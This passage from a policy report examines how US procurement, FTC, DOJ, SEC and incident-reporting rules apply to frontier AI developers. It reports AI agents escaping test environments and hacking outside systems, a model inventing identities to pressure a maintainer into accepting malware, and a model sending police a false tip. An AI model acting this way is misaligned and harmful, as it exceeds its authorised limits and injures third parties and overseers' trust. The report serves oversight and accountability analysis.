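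The clause applies when an agency buys a system in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of the model. It generally doesn't cover a contractor's own back-office use of AI. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists most of the deadlines below, and Will adds the deadline for weaker safeguards.

| Event | What the seller must do |
|---|---|
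| Adding or replacing a language model | Give written notice 30 days beforehand |
| The model's provider retires it | Give notice within 5 business days of hearing from the provider |
| A change that materially weakens safeguards, worsens performance or increases bias | Give notice within 7 days |
| A material violation of the clause | Give notice within 72 hours of learning of it |
| An incident that may affect government data | Report within 72 hours of discovery, send daily updates until it is resolved, and preserve evidence for 90 days |

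The seller must also provide ways for people to oversee the model and intervene. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* explains that if the system searches for information or takes actions in several steps, it must supply a summary of the steps it records. After an incident, these records would help an agency work out what went wrong.

Under the clause, the government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments" of the model for safety, truthfulness and other factors, and it can suspend use at any time, even if the seller has done nothing wrong. But the clause does not require a model to pass a safety test before an agency buys it, and it does not call for an outside evaluator.

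Its definition of an incident is also narrow. The June draft would have required sellers to report any incident affecting a contractor that handled government data. The final version covers only incidents that may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the data itself, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). Suppose a developer discovers that a model it sells to the government broke into another company's network during a training exercise. If the break-in put no government data at risk, the 72-hour duty would probably not apply.

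Industry pressure weakened some terms and improved others. The first draft, in March, gave the government a licence to use a seller's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". GSA removed that term in June, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes. GSA also replaced detailed rules on ideological bias with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" at accuracy. But the clause still overrides a seller's conflicting commercial terms, which remains a complaint in the industry.

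A company that resells another company's model must notify the government of changes and incidents that may be known only to the developer. It must also pass the relevant duties down to subcontractors that handle government data, but a small reseller may have little power to make a frontier developer accept them.

### Defence contracts and the plan for Pentagon-led testing

The Defense Department issued its own guidance on M-26-04 in a memo to acquisition leaders on 20 October 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Officials may ask a seller about training, evaluations, content moderation and safeguards, depending on the system's use and risk. A seller has 15 business days to answer a written notice that its model appears to have broken the neutrality rules, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

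An older defence clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors to report a cyber incident within 72 hours if it affects sensitive defence information or the systems that hold it, and to keep images of the affected systems for 90 days. As with GSA's clause, the duty depends on what data is involved. A model that deceives its operator does not trigger it unless there is also a cyber incident.

In the annual defence law for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Department of Defense to develop security requirements for the AI it buys and to write them into contracts. Those requirements concern threats such as theft and tampering. They could make a developer protect its model's weights better, but they would not show whether the model behaves safely.

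In spring 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director discussed a broader plan, in which the Pentagon would lead safety tests of AI models that federal, state and local governments deploy. Two sources described the plan as "fairly far along" in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*. One said that work on it had begun before the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview alarmed officials.

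Executive Order 14409, which followed in June, instead relied on voluntary testing before release. It did not create a general duty for agencies to wait for a Pentagon test before deploying a model. The closest remaining measure is GSA's right to run its own assessments, which it may choose not to use.

The part of the plan about states would have needed more than purchasing power. The Pentagon cannot order a state to test software that the state buys with its own money. Congress could make such testing a condition of federal grants. States and cities can also buy technology through some GSA contracts, so a stronger GSA clause would cover those purchases without requiring an order.

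### How purchasing rules created private assessors

The government rarely has enough staff to inspect every supplier, and it has twice dealt with this by making suppliers hire private assessors. FedRAMP, the approval programme for cloud services, began in 2011. The Defense Department later created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information.

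| | FedRAMP | CMMC |
|---|---|---|
| What the assessor checks | The security of a cloud service | A contractor's protection of defence information |
| Who accredits the assessor | The American Association for Laboratory Accreditation, with recognition by FedRAMP | The Cyber AB, a non-profit working under a Defense Department contract |
| Who pays | The cloud company | The contractor |
| Number of assessors | About 40 in 2025 | Roughly 80 in late 2025 |
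| Cost | Tens of thousands to millions of dollars for the whole approval process | About $105,000 for a small company and $118,000 for a larger one every three years, by official estimate |

The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, collected the FedRAMP cost estimates for a 2024 report. The CMMC figures leave out what a company spends to meet the security standard, which can be far more than the assessment costs.

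Neither system lets the assessor make the rules. A FedRAMP assessor sends its report to the government, and a federal agency decides whether the risk is acceptable. A CMMC assessor can issue a certificate itself, but it must pass a security assessment by the Defense Department and may not certify a company that it has recently advised.

For most of FedRAMP's history, approvals often took more than a year. In 2025 its managers cleared a backlog and approved more than twice as many services as in the previous year, partly by simplifying their own review. The delays had therefore come from the government's review as well as from the private assessors. A similar scheme for AI would also need government staff who could read the assessors' reports and act on them.

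FedRAMP has had trouble with a powerful supplier too. ProPublica reported in 2026 that government reviewers had spent years asking Microsoft how GCC High, its cloud service for sensitive government data, protected information as it moved between servers. In late 2024 the reviewers wrote that they lacked confidence in the service's security because documentation was missing. FedRAMP still approved it, partly because so many agencies and contractors already used it. An agency that adopted a frontier model before asking for tests could end up in the same position.

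CMMC's main difficulty is scale. The Defense Department estimated that about 76,600 companies would eventually need an outside certificate, which lasts three years. That comes to around 25,500 assessments a year, or 320 for each of 80 assessors. The department planned to make outside certificates a general requirement for the relevant new contracts on 10 November 2026, but assessors had issued only several hundred by late 2025. In January 2025 the department's inspector general also found that officials lacked an adequate quality check on how assessors became authorised.

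A similar requirement for frontier AI would cover only a handful of developers, so a shortage of assessors on CMMC's scale is unlikely. The lack of a standard is a harder problem. CMMC assessors mostly check 110 security requirements that NIST had already published, but no comparable list exists for deciding whether a frontier model is safe enough. Two competent evaluators could therefore test the same model and reach different conclusions, and a developer could hire the more lenient one.

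### A possible clause for a frontier model

An agency could adapt parts of these schemes to a single purchase. The draft below uses the notice periods from GSA's clause and adds tests and a broader definition of an incident.

1. This clause applies to the model that the Contractor supplies under this contract ("the Model") and to any version that replaces it.
2. At least 30 days before the Agency begins using the Model, the Contractor shall provide an evaluation report from CAISI or from an independent evaluator that the Agency has accepted. The report shall cover help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons, behaviour outside an operator's limits, and the strength of safeguards. It shall describe the evaluator's access and any test that the evaluator could not complete.
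3. The evaluator's fee shall not depend on its findings. The Contractor shall pay the fee and may include it in the contract price.
4. The Contractor shall give 30 days' notice before replacing the Model and 7 days' notice before any planned change that could materially weaken its safeguards. The Agency may require new tests of whatever the change affects.
5. The Contractor shall notify the Agency within 72 hours of learning that the Model, or a closely related model, has caused serious harm or acted outside an operator's limits in a way that could recur in the Agency's use. This duty applies wherever the event happened and whether or not it affected government data.
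6. The Agency may run its own tests and may suspend use of the Model. If the Contractor does not correct a serious flaw within 30 days of written notice, the Agency may terminate the contract for default.
7. The Agency shall protect the Contractor's confidential information. It shall not treat a safeguard that the Contractor disclosed before award as a breach of this contract.

The first paragraph ties the clause closely to the product, which keeps it away from the dispute over the vaccine mandate. Paragraph 5 covers events elsewhere in the company, but only if they provide information about the model the agency uses. A reseller could not comply with it on its own, so it would need a matching promise from the developer.

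One agency could negotiate these terms for a single contract fairly quickly. To put them in all its AI contracts, GSA would normally have to publish them for comment, because federal law requires this for purchasing policies that significantly affect contractors. Agencies should also share the evaluation report with each other. FedRAMP already lets one agency reuse another's security review, and a developer would have good reason to object if 20 agencies each asked for the same tests.

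### The designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

Paragraph 7 of the draft responds to a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department over a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks. It would not let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded a term allowing "all lawful use", and Anthropic refused.

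On 27 February 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth made a formal determination on 3 March. The department's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

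The department relied on two statutes that use similar terms for the danger but define it differently. Section 3252 of title 10 covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it.

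Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. On 27 August a federal district court in California set aside the designation under section 3252, reasoning that enforcing contractual limits in good faith did not make Anthropic an adversary. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its public views on AI, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports.

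On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude under section 4713 when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but said the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). It found no causal link between the designation and Anthropic's advocacy, because the department had kept doing business with the company through years of it.

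Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should be read in light of the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so cover only subversive or deceptive acts. Otherwise, the government could designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction the government disliked.

In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Courts grant few such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the designation binds contractors despite the California ruling.

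The department has a reasonable argument for refusing to depend on Claude. A commander needs to know that software will work in an operation, and a supplier that disagrees with the mission could change a later version. This is a good reason to end the contract but a weaker one to stop other companies from using Claude in their defence work, especially where the software is never used in a weapon or a surveillance system. The majority accepted that the department could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing each use, and so gave little weight to the burden on those companies.

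The ruling could also apply far beyond AI safeguards. National Law Review notes that almost any software company can push an update or cut off a customer who doesn't pay, and that either ability might now count as a supply-chain risk. An official who wanted to punish a supplier for some other reason could therefore easily find a lawful ground. Whether that happened to Anthropic is disputed, since the California court found retaliation and the D.C. Circuit did not.

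GSA's clause requires sellers to report when a model's safeguards weaken, whereas the Defense Department treated two of Anthropic's restrictions as a security threat. A developer that sells to both has to guess which safeguards the government wants. Purchasing power can make models safer only if the officials who use it want that, and they can also use it to push a developer to remove limits.

### How much leverage the government has as a customer

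Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each received a $200 million Pentagon agreement in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government*. Anthropic's was to run for two years, so it was worth at most $100 million a year. That was about 0.7% of the annual revenue rate of about $14 billion that the company reported in February 2026, the month of the break. The share would be smaller now because Anthropic has grown.

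Civilian sales give agencies even less direct leverage. In August 2025 Anthropic was offering Claude to federal agencies for $1. A developer selling at that price wants influence, experience and future business, and it might withdraw if a contract required an expensive audit. Total federal spending on frontier models is hard to establish, partly because agencies often buy them as part of cloud services and other software.

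The government has much more leverage indirectly, through its contractors. Federal contractors employ about a fifth of American workers, by the Labor Department's estimate, and a company that can't use a model in its government work may drop it altogether to avoid using it there by mistake. Anthropic's finance chief told the California court in March that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, many times the value of its Pentagon agreement. Anthropic kept its two restrictions, and its reported valuation rose above $900 billion, which the D.C. Circuit cited when it doubted the harm to the company's reputation.

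A safety clause would require much less of a developer than the Pentagon asked of Anthropic. A $1 million evaluation would equal 1% of a year's payments under a $100 million-a-year contract, and most developers would probably accept that to keep the customer. The same evaluation would not be worthwhile for a $1 sale unless the agency paid for it or other agencies could reuse the results.

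## Investigations and enforcement under general law

Laws on fraud, computer hacking and unfair business practices apply to AI developers even if they turn down federal contracts. Congress wrote those laws for businesses in general, so agencies can enforce them against AI developers without issuing a new rule. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone furthest so far by opening an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in the summer of 2026.

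### How the FTC gets information

Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC order companies to file special reports about their business, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 the FTC sent such orders to five companies about partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers. It gave them 45 days to answer questions, including how the partnerships affected decisions about new products.

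The agency could also use section 6(b) to ask frontier developers which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they found, although an order to ten or more companies would need approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Unlike a BIS survey under the Defense Production Act, these orders would not need a connection to national defence, and section 6(b) has no expiry date.

The FTC can use a civil investigative demand, which is a subpoena for a particular investigation, to require documents, written answers and sworn testimony from anyone who may have information about a possible violation. That could include an independent evaluator that tested the developer's model, and a confidentiality agreement would not normally excuse the evaluator from answering. The FTC must state what conduct it is investigating and which law may apply. If the recipient refuses, the agency has to ask a federal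 court to enforce the demand. Courts usually do so under the lenient test in *Morton Salt*, a case about the FTC's own demands for reports.

Both powers clearly cover the results of tests a developer has already run. It is much less clear that they would support an order to run new tests, and the same is true of section 705 of the Defense Production Act.

### Deceptive safety claims

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

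In November 2024 the FTC settled a case of this kind with Evolv, which sells AI-powered weapons scanners to schools. The agency alleged that Evolv had exaggerated how well the scanners worked, and that one had missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. The settlement barred unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts.

A frontier developer would be in similar trouble if it advertised that it tested every model for cyberattack skills before release and then skipped the tests. A vague claim, such as "our safest model yet", would be much harder to challenge.

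Section 5 can also help the FTC enforce some voluntary pledges. Under the former Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield arrangements, American companies could choose to follow European privacy principles, and the FTC brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to be taking part. It could try the same approach with a signatory of the White House Accord that advertised an external audit but never had one. The company would probably argue that few consumers choose a chatbot because it has been audited.

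The drawback is that a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less. One that publishes a detailed safety policy and breaks it is easier to sue for deception than one that publishes nothing.

### When an agent breaks into someone else's system

A practice can be unfair under the Act even if the company has broken no promise. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

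Suppose a developer gives an AI agent a hacking exercise in what should be an isolated environment. The isolation fails, and the agent breaks into a company that stores other people's software and copies its users' passwords.

The injury would probably be substantial if thousands of users had to replace their passwords or lost money to fraud. Without such losses, the case would be harder to make. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed unexpected interactions between its models and the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. OpenAI said the models had accessed only public information. If so, it is difficult to identify an injured consumer, though the FTC could argue that the same practice was likely to injure people later.

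The developer might argue that the agent's unpredictable behaviour caused the break-in. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), Neovi's website let customers create and send cheques without properly verifying that they owned the bank accounts. The Ninth Circuit held Neovi responsible for an unfair practice even though fraudsters had written the bad cheques. A developer that itself starts the agent is closer to the harm than Neovi was, because no outside criminal is involved.

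The users could not reasonably have avoided the injury, since they had no dealings with the developer and did not know about the exercise. The main dispute would be over the benefits. Hacking exercises help developers find dangers before release, so the FTC would do better to challenge the poor isolation than the exercise itself. The agency would have a good case if better isolation would have cost little or if staff had ignored an earlier escape, but a weak one if the developer had used the best precautions available.

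The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, seems open to such a case. In September 2026 he suggested that developers should be liable for the harm when their instructions to agents in tests lead to hacks, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. But as a commissioner in 2024 he opposed a case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake reviews, because he did not think an AI tool should be illegal merely because someone might use it for fraud. The FTC withdrew its order against Rytr in December 2025. His two positions are compatible because Rytr's users would have written the fake reviews, whereas a developer directs its own tests. He therefore seems more likely to sue over an agent's break-in than over a model that helps a criminal.

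### The 2026 investigation

The FTC confirmed its industry-wide investigation on 30 September. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported incidents in which their agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. A senior FTC official told ABC News that the investigation concerned unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers (The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026)). The agency did not say whether it had found any violations.

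On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, each more than 50 pages long. The News International reports that the investigation focuses on whether the companies took reasonable precautions against unpredictable behaviour, including unauthorised actions during tests. A similar question would decide the example above.

| Date | Power | Recipients | What the FTC asked about |
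|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Section 6(b) | Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | Partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers |
| September 2025 | Section 6(b) | Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI | Chatbots that act as companions, and how the companies test for harm to children |
| October 2026 | Civil investigative demands | Anthropic, OpenAI | Safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies |

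The FTC also planned to question senior executives and to send demands to third parties later, according to Axios' source. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says the agency could also make the companies testify before Congress, but this seems to be a mistake, because the FTC can compel testimony only for its own investigation and Congress issues its own subpoenas.

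As a vice chair of the SIF, Ferguson helps advise the President on AI policy while his agency, the FTC, investigates two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes the task force as more interested in American leadership than in regulation. State attorneys general can also enforce consumer protection laws, and eight of them sued OpenAI in the same week.

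### What a settlement can impose

For a first violation of section 5, the FTC can usually get an order to stop the practice but not a fine. Many companies settle instead of going to trial, and in a settlement they can accept duties that no statute or regulation contains. If they later violate the order, they face civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

Facebook's settlement is the best-known example. The FTC alleged that the company had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly made it public or shared it. The settlement order, which became final in 2012, required Facebook to run a privacy programme and hire an independent professional to assess it every two years for 20 years. The assessor had to certify whether the privacy controls worked well enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected. Facebook chose and paid the assessor,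 subject to the FTC's approval.

The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's controls for February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that they were effective. During that period, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained Facebook users' data. The data had come from an app that collected information on up to 87 million people. Journalists and a whistleblower revealed the full extent of this to the public in 2018.

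In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order and accepted a stricter one. The new assessor must gather and test evidence itself and may not rely mainly on managers' statements. The FTC can remove the assessor. Facebook must also report any compromise of 500 or more users' data to the FTC and the assessor within 30 days of discovering it.

In 2023 the FTC said the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the company's privacy programme. The FTC proposed further restrictions, which the company opposed. This suggests that the stricter terms helped, since the assessor reported problems that could lead to action. But this is only one company, and its privacy programme also changed a great deal between the two assessments.

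When a company refuses to settle, the FTC cannot always order what it could have obtained in a settlement. A billing manager at LabMD, a medical testing company, installed file-sharing software that exposed a file with personal details of about 9,300 people. After an administrative trial and appeal, the FTC ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit threw out the order because it did not tell the company to do or stop doing anything specific. A judge asked to punish a violation would have had to decide what counted as reasonable.

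The Eleventh Circuit assumed that LabMD's poor security was an unfair practice, so the ruling limits what the FTC can order more than which cases it can bring. The ruling binds courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. But a company can challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, so a developer with customers across the country could choose the Eleventh.

An order to "make AI agents reasonably safe" would have the same defect. The FTC would need to specify actions, for example:

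- block all outside network connections during hacking exercises, and have someone outside the test team check the block before each one
- keep records of what agents do for at least a year
- stop an exercise within an hour of detecting an escape
- give an assessor approved by the FTC access to the records and to staff who ran the tests.

A developer that settles gives up its right to challenge the order in court, but precise terms are still useful because they make a later violation easier to prove. But precise terms also become outdated faster. A 20-year duty to run a named test would outlast any test that exists now, so the order should let the assessor propose replacement tests for the FTC to approve.

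### The Justice Department's task force and guidance

The task force that DOJ announced on 5 November can ask prosecutors to notify it when they open an AI-related investigation and again before they file charges or settle. Prosecutors can skip notification in an emergency, such as when they might lose evidence, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The department says the process should not slow cases down. In National Law Review's view, it naturally will, and it also gives companies' lawyers another office to approach.

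The task force also took over the staff and open cases of an earlier task force, which the department had set up in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws. The same group therefore coordinates both prosecutions of AI misconduct and lawsuits against states that regulate AI.

The guidance of 3 December is a memo from Attorney General Todd Blanche to federal prosecutors. Prosecutors already had a general guide to judging compliance programmes, and in 2024 the Justice Department added questions on AI, such as how much human judgement a company uses to check its systems. The new memo adds six principles. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) describes the principle on records in most detail.

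Prosecutors should examine whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people told an AI system to do, what warnings they received and what the system did. Blanche gives the example of zero data retention, in which the model's provider does not store prompts and answers. Prosecutors should ask whether that choice was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. They should also ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems.

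When a company delegates work to an AI system, prosecutors should also look at who was responsible for overseeing it and whether the controls suited the risks. Instructions to "follow the law" are not enough. Poor controls do not usually prove criminal intent, although Robinson notes exceptions such as the Bank Secrecy Act. Prosecutors may give a company credit for a sensible programme that failed to prevent misconduct, particularly if the programme detected the problem in time for the company to fix and report it.

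Smalley reports that Blanche does not require any particular testing method. But Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the task force, said in the Department of Justice's announcement that the public would be better protected if companies would limit agents' authority, monitor them in real time and "welcome independent testing". So a developer that never hires an outside evaluator breaks no rule, but it will have less evidence if it later needs to persuade prosecutors that its own tests were good enough.

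The guidance may not matter much for the break-in described earlier, because the break-in may not have been a crime. The main federal hacking statute covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors would struggle to prove intent if nobody at the developer intended or expected the agent to leave the test environment.

A second escape would be more serious, because managers would know about the first. Courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge when someone believes a fact is very likely and deliberately avoids confirming it. An evaluator's report can help the company by showing that managers looked for the danger, or hurt the company by showing that they knew about the danger and ignored the report's warnings.

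The memo also refers to civil suits under the False Claims Act, which could matter more to developers that sell to the government. If a developer knowingly gave an agency a false test report to win a contract, it could owe three times the government's losses, plus penalties. An employee who knew about the false report could sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money.

### Why companies follow guidance that binds nobody

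In its guide to evaluating compliance programmes, the Department of Justice (2024) tells prosecutors to consider a company's programme as it stood at the time of the offence and as it stands when they decide on charges. A company can therefore benefit from improvements it makes after an incident. The quality of the programme can also affect the fine and whether the company has to accept an outside monitor.

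Under the federal Sentencing Guidelines, a company starts with five culpability points, and an effective compliance programme can remove three. With no other adjustments, this lowers the recommended fine from 1–2 times a base amount to 0.4–0.8 times. On a base amount of $50 million, the range falls from $50–100 million to $20–40 million. The company does not get this reduction if it unreasonably delays reporting the offence.

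Prosecutors also negotiate reductions in fines directly. SAP, a German software company, had its fine in a bribery case reduced by 40%, partly because it withheld pay from the employees responsible. Law360's *DOJ Adds AI Risk To Corporate Compliance Program* quotes a senior DOJ official who used the case to urge companies to "call us before we call you".

Companies have to prepare before they know whether anyone will investigate them. Their lawyers turn the prosecutors' questions into a checklist, and their directors want to be able to answer those questions. Other agencies use the same method. In November 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees wholesale electricity and gas markets, recommended that energy traders audit their AI-generated strategies and test them against past data. Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026) explains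 that using AI is no defence to a charge of market manipulation.

The incentive is only as strong as the threat of prosecution. An energy trader knows that market manipulation is illegal and that the regulator looks for it, but a frontier developer has much less to fear if its most dangerous incidents involve no criminal intent.

### What a developer must tell investors

A company that sells shares to the public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The statement must describe the main risks to investors, significant legal proceedings and the effects of government regulation. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. To decide whether a possible event is material, courts consider both its probability and its likely size, so a company may have to disclose the risk of even an unlikely accident if the accident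 could destroy the company.

Anthropic's October 2026 filing makes these rules apply to a frontier developer. Investors would want to know about the June suspension of two of its models and the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, because the government could restrict another model or drive away more customers. They would also want to know about the FTC investigation and the break-ins by the company's agents.

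Warning investors that an event might happen can mislead them if the event has already happened. In 2019 Facebook paid the SEC $100 million over Cambridge Analytica because it had told investors that its data might be misused when it knew that this had already occurred. A developer should therefore not tell investors that its agents "could" escape a test environment if they have already done so.

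The SEC has also acted against "AI washing", or false and exaggerated claims about AI. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, said in March 2026 that this includes overstating what a company's real AI systems can do, according to National Law Review's *Building an AI Governance Program That Satisfies Both DOJ and SEC Compliance*. A company that exaggerated its safeguards to investors could face a similar case.

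Investors can also sue if a registration statement contains a material error or leaves out a required fact, and buyers of the shares can recover losses without proving that the company intended to mislead them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can avoid liability by showing that they investigated carefully, so they have a reason to ask for outside evidence about safety. An evaluator that agrees to be named as an expert in the statement can also be liable for its part. That liability would encourage careful work, but a small non-profit might refuse the risk.

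Securities law protects investors, so it is a poor substitute for a safety rule. A developer that states prominently that its models might cause a catastrophe would have met its duty to disclose that risk, even if it then released them without further tests.

### Whether enforcement comes too late

Most enforcement begins after something has gone wrong, and it can take years. The LabMD file was exposed in 2008, the FTC filed its complaint in 2013, and the appeals court ruled in 2018. A frontier developer might replace its models ten times in a decade. An order issued ten years after an incident would do little for the people affected, and a fine cannot undo harm such as a major attack on a hospital network.

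Agencies can investigate much earlier than they can win a case. A section 6(b) order requires no victim, and a civil investigative demand requires only a possible violation. The FTC sent its demands to Anthropic and OpenAI about three months after the attack on Hugging Face. Executives who know they may have to explain a decision under oath have a reason to check that the next test is isolated before they run it. The records investigators obtain may also reveal near misses that the companies never disclosed.

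The unfairness test also helps because it covers practices that are "likely to cause" injury. If the FTC has reason to believe that a company is about to violate the Act, it can ask a federal court for an injunction. In principle, the agency could try to stop a developer from running more hacking exercises until the developer fixed a known flaw in their isolation. The agency would need good evidence that harm was likely, and a judge would have to weigh the public interest. Trying to block the release of a model on these grounds would be far more ambitious, and the developer could argue that Congress never gave the FTC a licensing power.

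Early investigation also depends on officials knowing where to look. The 2026 inquiry started from public incidents, some of which the developers had disclosed themselves. If a developer keeps a dangerous escape secret, the FTC may never know which documents to request. Even if the FTC requests the right documents, a civil investigative demand does not stop the developer from releasing its next model while officials are still reading them.

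## Reporting incidents to the federal government

No federal law in force in 2026 placed a general duty on developers to tell the government when an AI system escaped a test environment or caused harm. Officials have relied on developers' disclosures and on outsiders who happened to notice something. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 cases, disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October, in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. About half affected an outside party. The author, whose company sells security services, thinks the true number is probably above 80.

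Outsiders can take months to notice an incident. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website on 28 May and 9 June. Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI, reported the attempts to Canada on 28 September. It could not confidently say whose agents they were.

### The parts of an incident report

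NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes incident reporting, a formal notification to a designated government body, from information sharing, an ongoing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. A duty to report needs much more precise terms than an exchange does, because a company has to know when it has violated it.

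The trigger is the event that starts the duty to report. If only actual harm counts, officials never hear about escape attempts that a firewall happened to stop. If every odd action counts, they get thousands of trivial reports and may miss the serious ones.

The rule must also specify who has to report an incident. This summer, while UK AISI was testing whether Anthropic's Mythos 5 could break into a simulated network, the model invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malware. Anthropic would have to report this if the rule applied to developers, but if it applied to whoever operates the system, the duty might fall on UK AISI, which a US agency could not easily penalise.

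A reporting deadline needs a defined starting point. On 18 July another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). Anthropic would have missed a 72-hour deadline by six days if it ran from discovery, but if it ran from the event, the deadline would have passed more than two months before Anthropic knew about the tip.

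For this reason, reporting laws usually count the deadline from when a company discovers an incident. But a company that rarely checks its logs can then report later than one that checks them daily, so a reporting duty works best alongside a duty to monitor.

The first report can state only which system acted, what it did, whom it affected and whether it has stopped. Logs, causes and repairs can follow later. The rule must specify who may see the reports, since the details could help other companies protect themselves but could also help attackers find weaknesses. It must also specify whether regulators, prosecutors and people suing the company can use the reports against it.

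### The demand for immediate disclosure

On 9 October 2026 the SIF's leaders said that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately, help those affected and prevent a repeat. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they wrote. PJ Media pointed out that the statement did not specify a penalty for failing to disclose.

The demand has no clear legal basis, since the SIF has no powers of its own. A developer would not break the law just by ignoring the statement. Doing so would still be risky, because the task force's members include the chair of the FTC, and the Commerce Department has already suspended a model overnight.

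Scott Kupor, one of the SIF's vice chairs, said the group would coordinate enforcement under current law with the Justice Department, the FTC and the SEC. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* adds that legal experts expect difficulties, since Congress and the courts did not develop anti-hacking and product liability law with AI models in mind. Those laws also mainly punish harm and rarely require a company to report it.

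At its first meeting, on 15 October, the task force assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to design a reporting process. According to Stan, the process should give officials early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Two days later Jay Clayton, who leads the SIF, called the government "the cop on the beat" and said that a developer is responsible if its product hacks a website. MeriTalk (2026) reports that the task force was considering mandatory reporting.

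Michael described progress on national reporting standards when the group met again on 12 November. The commitments the companies made on 3 December, as Reuters lists them, cover auditors, board reviews and internal controls, but do not include a deadline for reporting incidents.

### The 12-month limit on liability

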